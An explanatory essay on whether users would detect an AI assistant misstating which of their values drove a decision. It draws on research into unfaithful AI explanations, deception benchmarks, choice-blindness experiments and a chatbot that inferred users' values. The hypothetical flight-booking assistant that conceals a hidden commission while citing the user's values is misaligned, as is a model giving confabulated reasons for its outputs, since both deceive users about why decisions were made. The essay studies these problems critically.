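# Would users notice if an AI misreported which of their values drove a decision?

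## What a false report about your values would be

A value report is a statement by an AI system about which of its user's values led it to a decision. For example, an assistant might book a flight and say, "I chose this one because you care about price." A value report that gives a false reason is a value misreport, whether the AI gave it by mistake or on purpose. Even if the flight is a sensible choice and the user does care about price, the report is false if the assistant chose the flight for a different reason.

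People increasingly let AI systems advise them or act for them, and the stated reason may be the only part of a decision they look at. Psychologists have studied how well people catch false statements about their own choices and attitudes. Computer scientists have studied whether AI explanations match what produced the output. Each of these experiments tests only part of whether users would notice a misreported value, so the first step is to define what they would have to notice.

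### One booking, two possible reasons

Suppose an assistant books flights for a user who cares about price, travel time and emissions. Two flights remain, each scored from 0 to 10 on all three. Higher is better, so a high price score means a cheap ticket.

| | Price | Travel time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Flight B | 5 | 8 | 4 |

A decision weight is a number for how much one consideration counts in a choice. The assistant multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and books the flight with the higher total. The three weights sum to 1. Subtracting B's total from A's leaves

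3 × price weight − 5 × time weight + 3 × emissions weight,

and A wins whenever this is above zero.

With weights of 0.6 for price, 0.2 for time and 0.2 for emissions, A wins by 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.4 points. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it wins by 0.6 − 1.0 + 1.8, which is again 1.4. A leads by 3 points on both price and emissions, so its margin is 3 − 8 × time weight, however the remaining weight is divided between those two. A therefore wins whenever the time weight is below 0.375. Someone who sees only that A was booked can infer that time weighed less than this, but not whether price or emissions mattered more.

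The reason for the booking differs, though. A driving value is one that would have changed the decision had it counted for less. In the first case, if the price weight is cut to zero and the other weights stay the same, B wins by 0.4. If the emissions weight is cut instead, A still wins, so price drove that decision and emissions did not. In the second case, emissions drove the decision and price did not. "Because you care about price" is therefore true of the first assistant and false of the second, although both booked the same seat. An outsider who cannot access the weights could still run a counterfactual test, which means changing one feature of the case, such as A's fare, and seeing whether the decision changes.

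A weighted sum is a simplification, even for people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted several models to people's choices between homes and between films, and the full weighted sum was the best fit for only 40% of participants. The rest used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. An AI model may not contain anything that corresponds neatly to three weights either. The sum is useful here because it defines what would make a value report true or false.

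### A commission that tips the choice

A user who hates long journeys might have weights of 0.2 for price, 0.6 for time and 0.2 for emissions. The sum is 0.6 − 3.0 + 0.6, so B should win by 1.8. But the company behind the assistant earns a hidden commission on A, which adds 2 points to A's total, so A wins by 0.2. The assistant tells the user that it chose A because "you care about price and emissions".

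The report still sounds right because she does care about both values, and A is better on both. But together they add only 1.2 points for A, while time adds 3.0 for B, so without the commission she would be on the faster flight.

With the commission included, price and emissions each pass the test for a driving value, because each contributes 0.6 and A leads by only 0.2. The assistant therefore named two values that did help A win. Its report is still false because it implies that the user's values settled the matter, when on balance they favored B. If the commission had been worth 4 points, A would have won even with price and emissions both at zero. The user would have read the same sentence, but the two values it named would have made no difference.

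### Three falsehoods, and what it takes to notice them

The crudest misreport names a value the user does not hold. Suppose a user has weights of 0.8 for price, 0.2 for time and 0 for emissions. Flight A is the right one for her, again by 1.4, but the assistant tells her it chose A because she cares about emissions. To notice the error, she needs to know her own values and read the sentence with some attention, but she needs no information about the assistant.

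A misreport can also name a value that the user holds but that did not drive the choice, as when the assistant gives emissions a weight of 0.6 and reports price as the reason. Knowing her own values is not enough for the user to catch this, and it can mislead her. Suppose she cares most about emissions, but the assistant wrongly used weights that favour price. She may object to a true report that price drove the choice, and accept a false report that emissions did because it matches her values. She can tell whether the stated reason describes her well, but to tell whether it describes the assistant's decision, she would need the weights it used or some way of probing them.

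In the commission case, the assistant misreports by omission, leaving out a factor that is not one of the user's values. To notice this, she would need to know that the company's commission exists and is large enough to matter. She has a partial defence if she can see flight B and knows her own weights, because she can then calculate that B should have won, though this is the work she had delegated. The defence also fails when the choice is close. A user whose time weight is 0.4 should get B by 0.2, and a commission worth 0.3 is enough to reverse that result. She would have to know her time weight to within about 0.025 to be sure that anything was wrong. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, participants knew their weights unusually well but were still off by 0.12 to 0.21 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

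All of these reports fail a standard that researchers on AI explanations call faithfulness, which requires an explanation to name the factors that actually produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires, among other things, that a faithful explanation be complete, meaning that it discloses every cause that was critical to the result, though not every internal calculation. A report that mentions price and emissions but not the commission is incomplete, even if price and emissions did play a part.

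Most tests of AI honesty don't cover this kind of misreport. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish fabrication (false content) from omission and "pragmatic distortion", their term for true statements that mislead through emphasis or framing. Of the 50 benchmarks for misleading output they surveyed, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and three touched on pragmatic distortion. The commission case combines omission with distortion, so developers have tested least for a misreport that users are also badly placed to catch.

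### Deception and confabulation

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without saying anything false, either by staying silent or by paltering, which is making a true statement to imply something false. The encyclopedia's example is Bill Clinton's remark that there "is" no improper relationship, which used the present tense to suggest that there had never been one. A company that tells its assistant to favour A, and to talk only about the ways A suits the customer, is paltering through the assistant.

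Confabulation is giving a false account of one's reasons or choices while believing it. Doctors use the word for a memory disorder, but philosophers also apply it to healthy people. *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* (Jefferson, 2018) describes the everyday form as sincerely believed explanations of behaviour that are poorly grounded and normally inaccurate. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) points out that the speaker lacks the information needed to explain the behaviour accurately. A short essay titled *Confabulation* gives an example close to the flight case. A member of a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya, citing Tim's confidence and experience, though Arya has just as much of both. Negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance, of which the panel member is unaware, decided the choice. The bias is harder to detect because the stated reasons are respectable.

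Either word needs care when applied to an AI system. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that tosses one coin to determine whether it says it will trade on insider information, and another to determine whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the program selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for misrepresentation of what the system knows, with intent to mislead and to achieve some objective, though the objective may come from outside the system. Shi and colleagues define deception more broadly, as any output that systematically produces false beliefs, whatever its cause. "Confabulation" also fits models only loosely, because its definition requires belief and it is unclear whether models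 have beliefs.

A user couldn't tell an assistant following a sales instruction from one that simply produced the most familiar-sounding reason, because both could give the same sentence about price and emissions. The difference matters more to whoever has to fix the problem. According to Shi and colleagues, changes to training should help when misleading output is a side effect of training, while misleading output that serves a goal calls for constraints on the goal.

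### Why a model's stated reason is a further output

AI assistants run on language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account by Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, explains that developers train these models on large amounts of data rather than programming them directly. During training, the models learn their own strategies, which are spread across the billions of computations they perform for each word, and developers cannot read these strategies directly.

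The model scores every possible next piece of text based on the text so far, and a selection rule picks one. That piece joins the text and the cycle repeats. When the user asks "why did you choose A?", the model runs a new computation on text that now includes the booking and the question. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) notes that nothing guarantees this computation will draw on whatever drove the original decision. The model may instead construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

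Shkolnikov shows the gap with a guessing game. A user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. If the game is run many times with randomness allowed only in the final reply, the model is in exactly the same state each time it is about to answer. It may still say 7 in one run and 3 in another. Because the runs were identical until then, different secret choices can't explain the different answers, and the number in a reply like "I had picked 7" would have been chosen only after the user asked for it.

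Anthropic traced the internal steps one of its Claude models uses to add 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people, and learned to do sums separately. If that is right, reports about values could go wrong in the same way. People also write a great deal about choosing flights for price and emissions, so a model could learn to give those reasons even when something else drove its choice.

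Eftekharizadeh measured the gap between actual and stated causes on a larger scale. The experiment gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When four models were asked afterwards to explain their answers, the explanations credited the expert in 1.8% of cases or fewer for three of them and 6.4% for the fourth. The three models with the measured shift were small by current standards, so the exact rates may not carry over to a commercial assistant. An explanation that doesn't mention the expert may also still have drawn on the added sentence.

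Larger models do better but still perform poorly. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment with planted answers in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also relay a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared how well six leading models judged an author's age and then told them the truth. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114, but it had been the least accurate and most confident model under blind presentation.

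### People misstate their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the classic evidence that humans share this weakness. Under the guise of a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether position might have played a part, almost everyone denied it.

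Another of their experiments is closer to a value report. Students memorised word pairs and later had to name a detergent. One pair was "ocean-moon", and the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" or that they liked the box. These reasons may well have been true, but they do not explain why the expected answers became twice as common.

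These results have limits. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. People also don't always prefer the right-hand side. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments, with items from highlighter pens to chewing gum, in which people favoured the middle. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a deeper, philosophical objection. It argues that position was a cause of the decision but not part of the process of deciding, so failing to report it does not show that introspection on that process is untrustworthy. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but it does less for value reports, because they are claims about what made the difference, and a commission can influence a choice from outside the process of deciding, just as position did.

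The strongest evidence that people can know their own values comes from Morris and colleagues, whose participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The reports closely matched the weights fitted to their choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. Around half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when those participants were excluded. So people can know their own values well when the attributes are laid out for them, and a user needs this knowledge to reject a value she does not hold. People do worse in other settings, notably experiments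 on choice blindness, in which they fail to notice that an answer presented as their own is not the one they gave.

The same researchers also paid a second group to study another person's 100 choices and infer the weights behind them. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. A user trying to work out what drove her assistant's decision is in the observers' position, but she has only one booking to study instead of 100 choices.

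## The moral survey that reversed people's answers

A user can reject a value she does not hold just by comparing what the assistant says with what she thinks. Choice blindness experiments test whether people make that comparison. A researcher records someone's choice or opinion, secretly alters the record, and asks the person to explain the altered version. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. Nisbett and Wilson could tell from the totals that position had influenced their shoppers, but not which shoppers it had influenced. With a swap, researchers know that each person who explains the altered choice is explaining a choice he or she did not make.

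### Swapped photographs

The first published experiment, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), used photographs of women's faces. Each of 120 participants looked at fifteen pairs and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each. The experimenter laid the two cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In three of the fifteen rounds, a card with the other face was hidden behind each picture, and the participant picked up the face they had rejected. They then explained their choice with that photograph in front of them.

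Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. They did no better when the two faces were dissimilar. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even with dissimilar faces and no time limit they caught no more than 27%. The researchers then asked everyone increasingly pointed questions, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspect photographs. Counting these later detections, the total across all conditions was at most 26%. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described such an experiment to the people who had reported nothing and asked whether they would notice a swap, and 84% said they would.

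Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman, so those features could not have led to the choice. Others fitted the original face, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Many people would not care much which of two strangers they had preferred, and the Lund University group behind the experiment later tested opinions that matter more.

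### How the page reversed a statement

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked people walking through a park to fill in a two-page survey on a clipboard. The 160 volunteers rated twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, for example that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it is wrong to shelter immigrants whom the government has ordered to leave.

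The trick changed the survey's statements but not the participants' ratings. Suppose a participant read that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism, and marked 8. The statement was printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over part of the first page. The page underneath had the same statement with "permitted" in place of "forbidden". When she folded the first page over the back of the clipboard to continue, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there. When she turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind, and her 8 was now next to the statement that surveillance ought to be permitted.

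The experimenter then asked her to read out and discuss three of her answers from that page, two of which now meant the opposite of what she had said. After she read each one, the experimenter put the position into words ("so you do agree that…") to keep her from misreading the scale.

Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as detected at the time if the participant gave any sign of noticing, such as changing the number or saying she must have misread the question earlier. Afterwards they asked what she thought of the questionnaire, then whether anything had seemed odd. Finally they showed her the trick and asked whether she had suspected anything like it. If she reported noticing or suspecting something at any of these stages, and could point to the altered statements, they counted a retrospective detection. They left out ratings of 5, because a neutral answer stays neutral when the statement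 is reversed.

| Statements | Detected at the time | Detected only when asked afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

The paper's text gives 8%, not 10.6%, for later detections among the principles. Hall and colleagues found no differences between individual statements within either group, so they reported only these pooled rates. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a problem thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

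To find out what people argued after accepting a reversal, the researchers gave transcripts to three raters who did not know the original answers. The raters placed each argument on the same 9-point scale. They mostly judged that participants were defending their original view when the statement was unaltered and the opposite view when they had accepted a reversal. The more extreme a participant's original rating, the more strongly she tended to argue for the view she had rejected. 53% of participants argued against their original view at least once, clearly enough for all three raters to agree.

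### Strong opinions helped, up to a point

Participants detected more reversals on statements they felt strongly about, but those who said that their moral opinions were strong in general detected no more than anyone else. The closer the original rating was to either end of the scale, the more likely people were to correct the reversal, though they still missed 31.4% of reversals when they had marked 1 or 9. Opinion strength may not fully explain this pattern, because the reversal turned a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4, and larger changes may be easier to see.

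Studies of political opinions show a similar pattern. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a survey on Swedish election issues. People who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, made no more corrections than others. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues surveyed several thousand people online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, which gave them enough data to look at single issues. Government supporters caught more reversals than opposition voters on welfare and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters caught more on corruption, which was central to their case against the government.

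Some answers are even harder to change without people noticing. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) describes an earlier study in which researchers altered people's answers about their own past misconduct, and participants missed only about 10% of the changes. A user would therefore probably object if an assistant misreported a conviction she had often defended, or a fact about her own life. Her preference for a cheap ticket over a quick one may be much weaker, and so easier to misreport without her noticing.

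### What remained a week later

In the moral survey, the researchers revealed the trick at the end of the session, so they could not see whether the reversed opinions would last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, in which the researchers waited a week before telling people. Participants rated twelve political statements on a tablet by marking a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. All participants read out the positions shown, and half also explained why they held them. They could press a button to change an answer. A few minutes later, and again about a week later, everyone rated the same statements on paper.

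Participants accepted about half of the altered answers in both experiments. They were more likely to correct an alteration if they had been more confident in their original answer and, in the second experiment, if they scored higher on a short test of analytic reasoning. Political involvement did not predict correction. When participants rated the statements again minutes later, their new ratings fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answers for 73% of the accepted alterations in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%, compared with 12% and 17% for answers the tablet had not altered.

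Giving reasons appeared to strengthen the effect. In the combined data, people who had only acknowledged a false answer moved about 20 points towards it within minutes, and were still about 10 points from their original rating a week later. People who had argued for the false answer moved about 30 points, and were still about 20 points away after a week. How long they spent arguing made no clear difference.

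However, these figures cover only the false answers that people accepted. People who accept a false answer may have weaker views, and weak views may drift more anyway. Because the tablet selected the statements to alter at random, a fairer comparison includes every altered answer, even those people corrected. On that comparison, the shift was 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 points after a week, so false answers did have a lasting effect, though a smaller one. The added effect of giving reasons is less certain, because across all altered answers it was only about 3 points in each experiment. That could be chance, although including the corrected answers would also dilute a real effect.

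Shifts in preference do not always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) swapped faces on a computer in Singapore, and people's ratings moved towards the face they had supposedly chosen. The 25 participants who rated the faces again about two weeks later showed no such shift.

Researchers also disagree about whether a false answer changes related decisions. In the Swedish election study, Hall and colleagues altered enough answers to put participants in the opposite political camp. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted the resulting overall score as their own. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group, and a tenth of them switched sides. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues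 ran a similar study and found no such effect. None of the 56 people they interviewed in person changed their voting intention. Online, 5% did, but so did 3.9% of a control group whose answers were unaltered, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) also found that people could defend an altered answer without changing their wider judgement. During the 2016 American election campaign, the researchers asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as experience, then moved their more extreme ratings towards the middle. Participants corrected 12% of the changes they discussed. One man who had rated Clinton far ahead on experience explained the altered answer by saying, "I think they're both experienced in their field." When told that most of their answers were "open-minded", 94% of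 participants justified that description of themselves. But they rated the candidates' competence no differently from a control group.

### Politeness, trust and covert detection

In these experiments, a participant who says nothing counts as having missed the change. But she may have noticed it and been too polite to tell the researcher, or sensed that the answer looked wrong and blamed her own memory.

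Hall and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that participants in the moral survey noticed the reversed answers but were too polite to say so. They told participants that they had no political agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions. A survey also makes it easy to object without accusing anyone, because people can say they marked the wrong box. Hall and colleagues thought the final interview would, if anything, overstate how many people noticed, because claiming a suspicion is less embarrassing than admitting to having argued against one's own view. They also report that participants seemed genuinely surprised when they saw how the trick worked.

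The Argentine online survey is a better test of whether people kept quiet out of politeness, because it involved no interviewer. The software displayed each answer and asked whether the participant would like to change it. People let 55% of 4,848 reversed answers stand, compared with 60% in the face-to-face version. The online survey made reversals easier to accept in one respect, since it always moved an answer just past the midpoint, to 40 or 60 out of 100. Even so, if people mostly kept quiet to spare an interviewer's feelings, removing the interviewer should have lowered acceptance more than it did.

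Rieznik and colleagues also found possible covert detection, in which someone registers a change without reporting it. Before participants could change an answer, they rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 for reversed answers that people let stand, and 80 for unaltered answers at about the same point on the scale. The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". A more ordinary explanation is that someone who originally marked 90 may feel unsure about an answer of 40 because it fits her opinion badly, even if she doesn't suspect that anyone changed it.

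Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, go further and argue that people often notice a swap but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs and were shown the wrong picture in eight of thirty rounds. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained what had happened and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all thirty. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and wrongly picked less than one pair each on average. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported it.

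A second experiment used black-and-white faces, more like those in the 2005 study, and gave weaker support. The 23 participants reported 60% of swaps at the time but could later identify only 29% of those they had not reported. They also picked out more pairs wrongly.

Neither measure proves that people knew about a swap when it happened. Someone who has just heard about the swaps can look at a pair, remember which picture she had to explain, and realise only then that she would have chosen the other. The pupil measurements avoid this problem because they were taken at the moment of the swap. But in the face experiment, pupils widened even at swaps that people neither reported nor later identified, so a wider pupil may not mean that the person was aware of anything. Members of the Lund group found a similar widening in an earlier study and, according to Grassi and colleagues, attributed it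 to mental effort.

The participants' own accounts are harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, the researchers asked an open question before explaining the swaps, and most of those who answered it mentioned that pictures had changed. Taya and colleagues had also found that an open question brought out more reports. In their study, 37.5% of participants reported a swap at the time, and the share rose to 75% when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task, though some of these reports may have been guesses. By contrast, Johansson and colleagues note that an opening question about anything odd would have added only one detection in their 2005 card experiment.

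A likely reason for the difference is that people expect computers to go wrong but have no reason to suspect a photograph sliding across a table. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to paper surveys and magic tricks, although they expect some covert detection there too. They also point out that trusting the altered record can be reasonable. People who see their own marks on a page have good evidence of what they said, and may sensibly conclude that they misremembered.

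For the moral survey, trust seems a better explanation than politeness. People who noticed a problem blamed themselves. Politeness can also hardly explain the effects in the tablet experiments, because a participant who kept quiet only to avoid awkwardness would have no reason to mark the false position on a fresh survey a week later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such shifts come from both people changing their minds and their memories fading. If so, some participants may have known that the answer had changed and still come to agree with it.

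### Whether silent noticing would protect a user

Noticing a misreport helps users only if they act on it. Ten of the 41 participants in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment never reported a swap. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture shown. The Argentine participants whose confidence dropped also did not correct the false answers.

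But silent doubts can build up. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants became more likely to speak up as the swaps continued. Only ten of the 41 reported the first swap, and several who spoke up later said that it had happened before. A person who uses the same assistant every day might also become suspicious, but only if the false reports were frequent enough to form a pattern and she could recognise them.

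Users can most easily recognise a misreport when it concerns their own answers, as in the moral survey. Participants had given the true answer minutes earlier and needed nothing else to catch the false one. The closest equivalent is an assistant that says "you told me emissions matter more to you than price" when the user said the reverse, or that attributes to users a value they do not hold. The experiments suggest that users would let many such statements pass, particularly on matters where their views are mild, and that some would move towards the view the assistant gave them. The rates may not carry over, because an assistant's sentence is weaker evidence than a page users filled in themselves, and people who know that AI systems make mistakes may object sooner. Strandberg and colleagues describe personal values as a subject for future work, since little is known about whether accepting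 a false answer about one's values changes later attitudes or behaviour.

The method cannot test whether users would notice a report that names a value they hold but that did not drive the decision, or one that omits a hidden commission. Participants in choice blindness experiments missed changes they knew enough to catch, but a user given either kind of report lacks the information to catch the error.

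## Machines that told people what they value

Participants in the moral survey could have caught the reversed answers by remembering what they had marked. A user often has no such memory to check against. If an assistant infers from her messages that she values tradition, she can only compare this with her own sense of what matters to her. Two experiments put people in roughly this position. In one, most participants found reasons for a randomly generated verdict. In the other, most preferred their own account of their values to the machine's.

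### The sham brain scanner

In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023) studied how people would react to a machine that could decode their thoughts. People are bad at predicting such reactions, so the researchers faked the machine using techniques from stage magic. Three of the researchers, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, had also worked on the choice blindness experiments with moral and political opinions.

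The 59 participants believed they were testing a new technology that read brains with the help of AI. The news site Futurism, which quotes the paper at length, describes a sham MRI scanner, a system for recording electrical brain activity, and a three-phase procedure. The machine first seemed to read participants' preferences, then to detect their errors, and finally to reveal their attitudes. By the time it made a claim they could not easily check, it appeared to have a record of being right. Many participants laughed or called it "cool", and one asked to see more. None voiced suspicion that it could not read minds.

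The machine supposedly detected attitudes that people held unconsciously. Someone who felt that a false result was wrong therefore had less reason to reject it, because she could conclude instead that she did not know her own mind.

In the last phase, the machine reported that each participant's brain showed either a positive or a negative attitude towards charity. The researchers had assigned these verdicts at random. About 80% of participants in both groups offered rationalisations, meaning reasons why they would hold the reported attitude. Those reasons may have included true facts about their lives, but they could not explain the verdict.

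The 80% figure doesn't measure how often participants missed a false verdict, because a random verdict is sometimes right. A participant who liked charities and was told that her brain did too had no error to notice. The negative verdict is probably the harder test, since few people think of themselves as hostile to charity, but participants rationalised it about as often as the positive one. Some may have been playing along, since people can suggest a reason for a strange result without believing it. But participants' stated attitudes also moved in the direction of the feedback, and because the feedback was assigned at random, it probably caused the change.

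### Attitudes moved, donations did not

The feedback did not affect how much participants donated. It may have changed only what people said, perhaps because they wanted to sound consistent with a machine they trusted. Or it may have changed their attitudes but not their donations, which may depend more on habit and on how much money a person can spare. With only 59 people divided between two verdicts, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect on donations.

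This result is fairly reassuring for someone who makes her own decisions, because a false statement about her values might change little beyond how she describes herself. It is less reassuring when an assistant decides for her, since the assistant may act on that description. Suppose it tells a traveller that she cares a great deal about emissions, and she comes to agree. If she books her own flight, she may still choose the fast one, as she always has. If the assistant asks about her priorities and books for her, her new answer could lead it to book the slower one. Olson and colleagues did not test delegated decisions, so this remains a conjecture.

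People may believe such claims even without an elaborate scanner. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants received invented predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality assessment. They rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal the predictions seemed, and generally found all three kinds convincing. People may therefore accept a plausible claim about themselves largely regardless of whether a machine made it.

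### A value portrait from a month of chat

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) gave people far more material to judge and far more information to judge it with. Its 20 participants, all in their twenties, exchanged casual messages with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a friend. Each participant sent about 160 messages over an average of 24 days, on topics such as work, food, games and family.

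For a baseline, participants filled in a questionnaire developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They rated 57 short descriptions, such as "It is important to her to be wealthy", from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three descriptions cover each of 19 values. To score each value, the researchers averaged its three ratings and subtracted the person's average across all 57, so that someone who rates everything high would not seem to value everything strongly. Someone who averaged 3 on wealth and 4 overall would score −1, meaning that wealth matters less to her than her values do on average.

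A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used the chats to answer the same 57 items as if it were the participant. For each item it produced a score, a confidence level, a reply in the participant's style and the evidence from the chats. The researchers collected these in a reasoning log that participants could read item by item.

Before they saw the log, participants compared unlabelled charts of the 19 values. They first compared the chart of their own answers with its opposite, then the model's chart with its opposite, and finally their own chart with the model's. In the last comparison, 15 of the 20 chose their own chart as the better picture of their values, and five chose the model's. If everyone had guessed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

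Some participants had mixed feelings that the forced choice didn't capture. One found loyalty and reliability in one chart but not in the other. The paper's table lists another participant among the 15, and the paper also quotes this person as saying that the model's chart was "even better than the one based on my survey". Those who preferred their own chart often said that Day had seen only part of their lives.

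### Where the model went wrong

The model's score matched the participant's exactly on 30.1% of items and fell within one point on 63.6%. Random guesses would match about 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time, so the model had learned something from the chats, but not much. For whole values, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

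Close guesses can also be misleading. On freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but its agreement score was only 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This can happen when nearly everyone rates a value highly, because a high guess is then usually close but does not distinguish one person from another. Users would rarely object to an assistant that told all of them "you like to think for yourself", even if it knew nothing about them. The model's agreement scores were highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

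The model tended to overstate how much participants valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably acquired this bias in training. It also confused private embarrassment with concern for public image, and treated subjects that never came up as ones the person did not care about. Six disagreements with the model show that participants reacted to these errors in different ways.

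| What is important to the person | Own score | Model's score | Participant's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | Accepted the model's reading |
| Caring for nature | 5 | 2 | Conceded that she did little for it |
| Caring for nature (another participant) | 6 | 2 | Thought his interest in meditation should have counted |
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | Called the evidence "super forced" |
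| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | Said she did not care what others thought |
| Power to make people do what he wants | 2 | 5 | Rejected the score as too high |

The model's evidence about wealth was the participant's mention of a cheap but good kebab. For shame, it relied on a participant's remark that she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and reported 95% confidence in its answer. She had scored herself three points lower than the model did. Participants often objected to the model's rating of how strongly they held a value, or to the evidence it cited, even when they recognised something of themselves in the answer. One called the portrait a good try, "but 6 is not the number I'd give".

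### When the explanation changed the person's mind

The participant who had scored national security at 5 accepted the model's score of 2 after reading the log. The model had chosen that score because the subject had never come up in his chats. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) regards this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. The subject's absence from his chats was poor evidence about his values, but a fluent explanation made it sound like a discovery. The paper adds that several participants noticed this bias in themselves as it was happening.

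Other changes of mind look like corrections. One woman realised she had misread questions about leadership that the model had interpreted correctly. Another said that Koreans tend to choose middle answers, and that she might answer more boldly a second time. The woman who conceded the point about nature is harder to classify. She still said she cared about it a lot, and agreed only that she did little to help. Whether this counts as a correction depends on whether valuing something requires acting on it, which the questionnaire does not settle.

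Yun and colleagues had no independent measure of what participants valued, so they could not count how many changes brought people closer to their actual values. They describe their results as evidence of how people perceive the model's understanding, and accept that a persuasive explanation may sway people even if it is unfaithful.

The logs did help participants find bad evidence. A cheap kebab, for example, is plainly weak evidence of a person's attitude to wealth. But participants could not see whether the kebab had led to the low score, or whether the model had produced that score for another reason and then found something to support it. A user who reads an assistant's reasons for booking a flight has the same difficulty.

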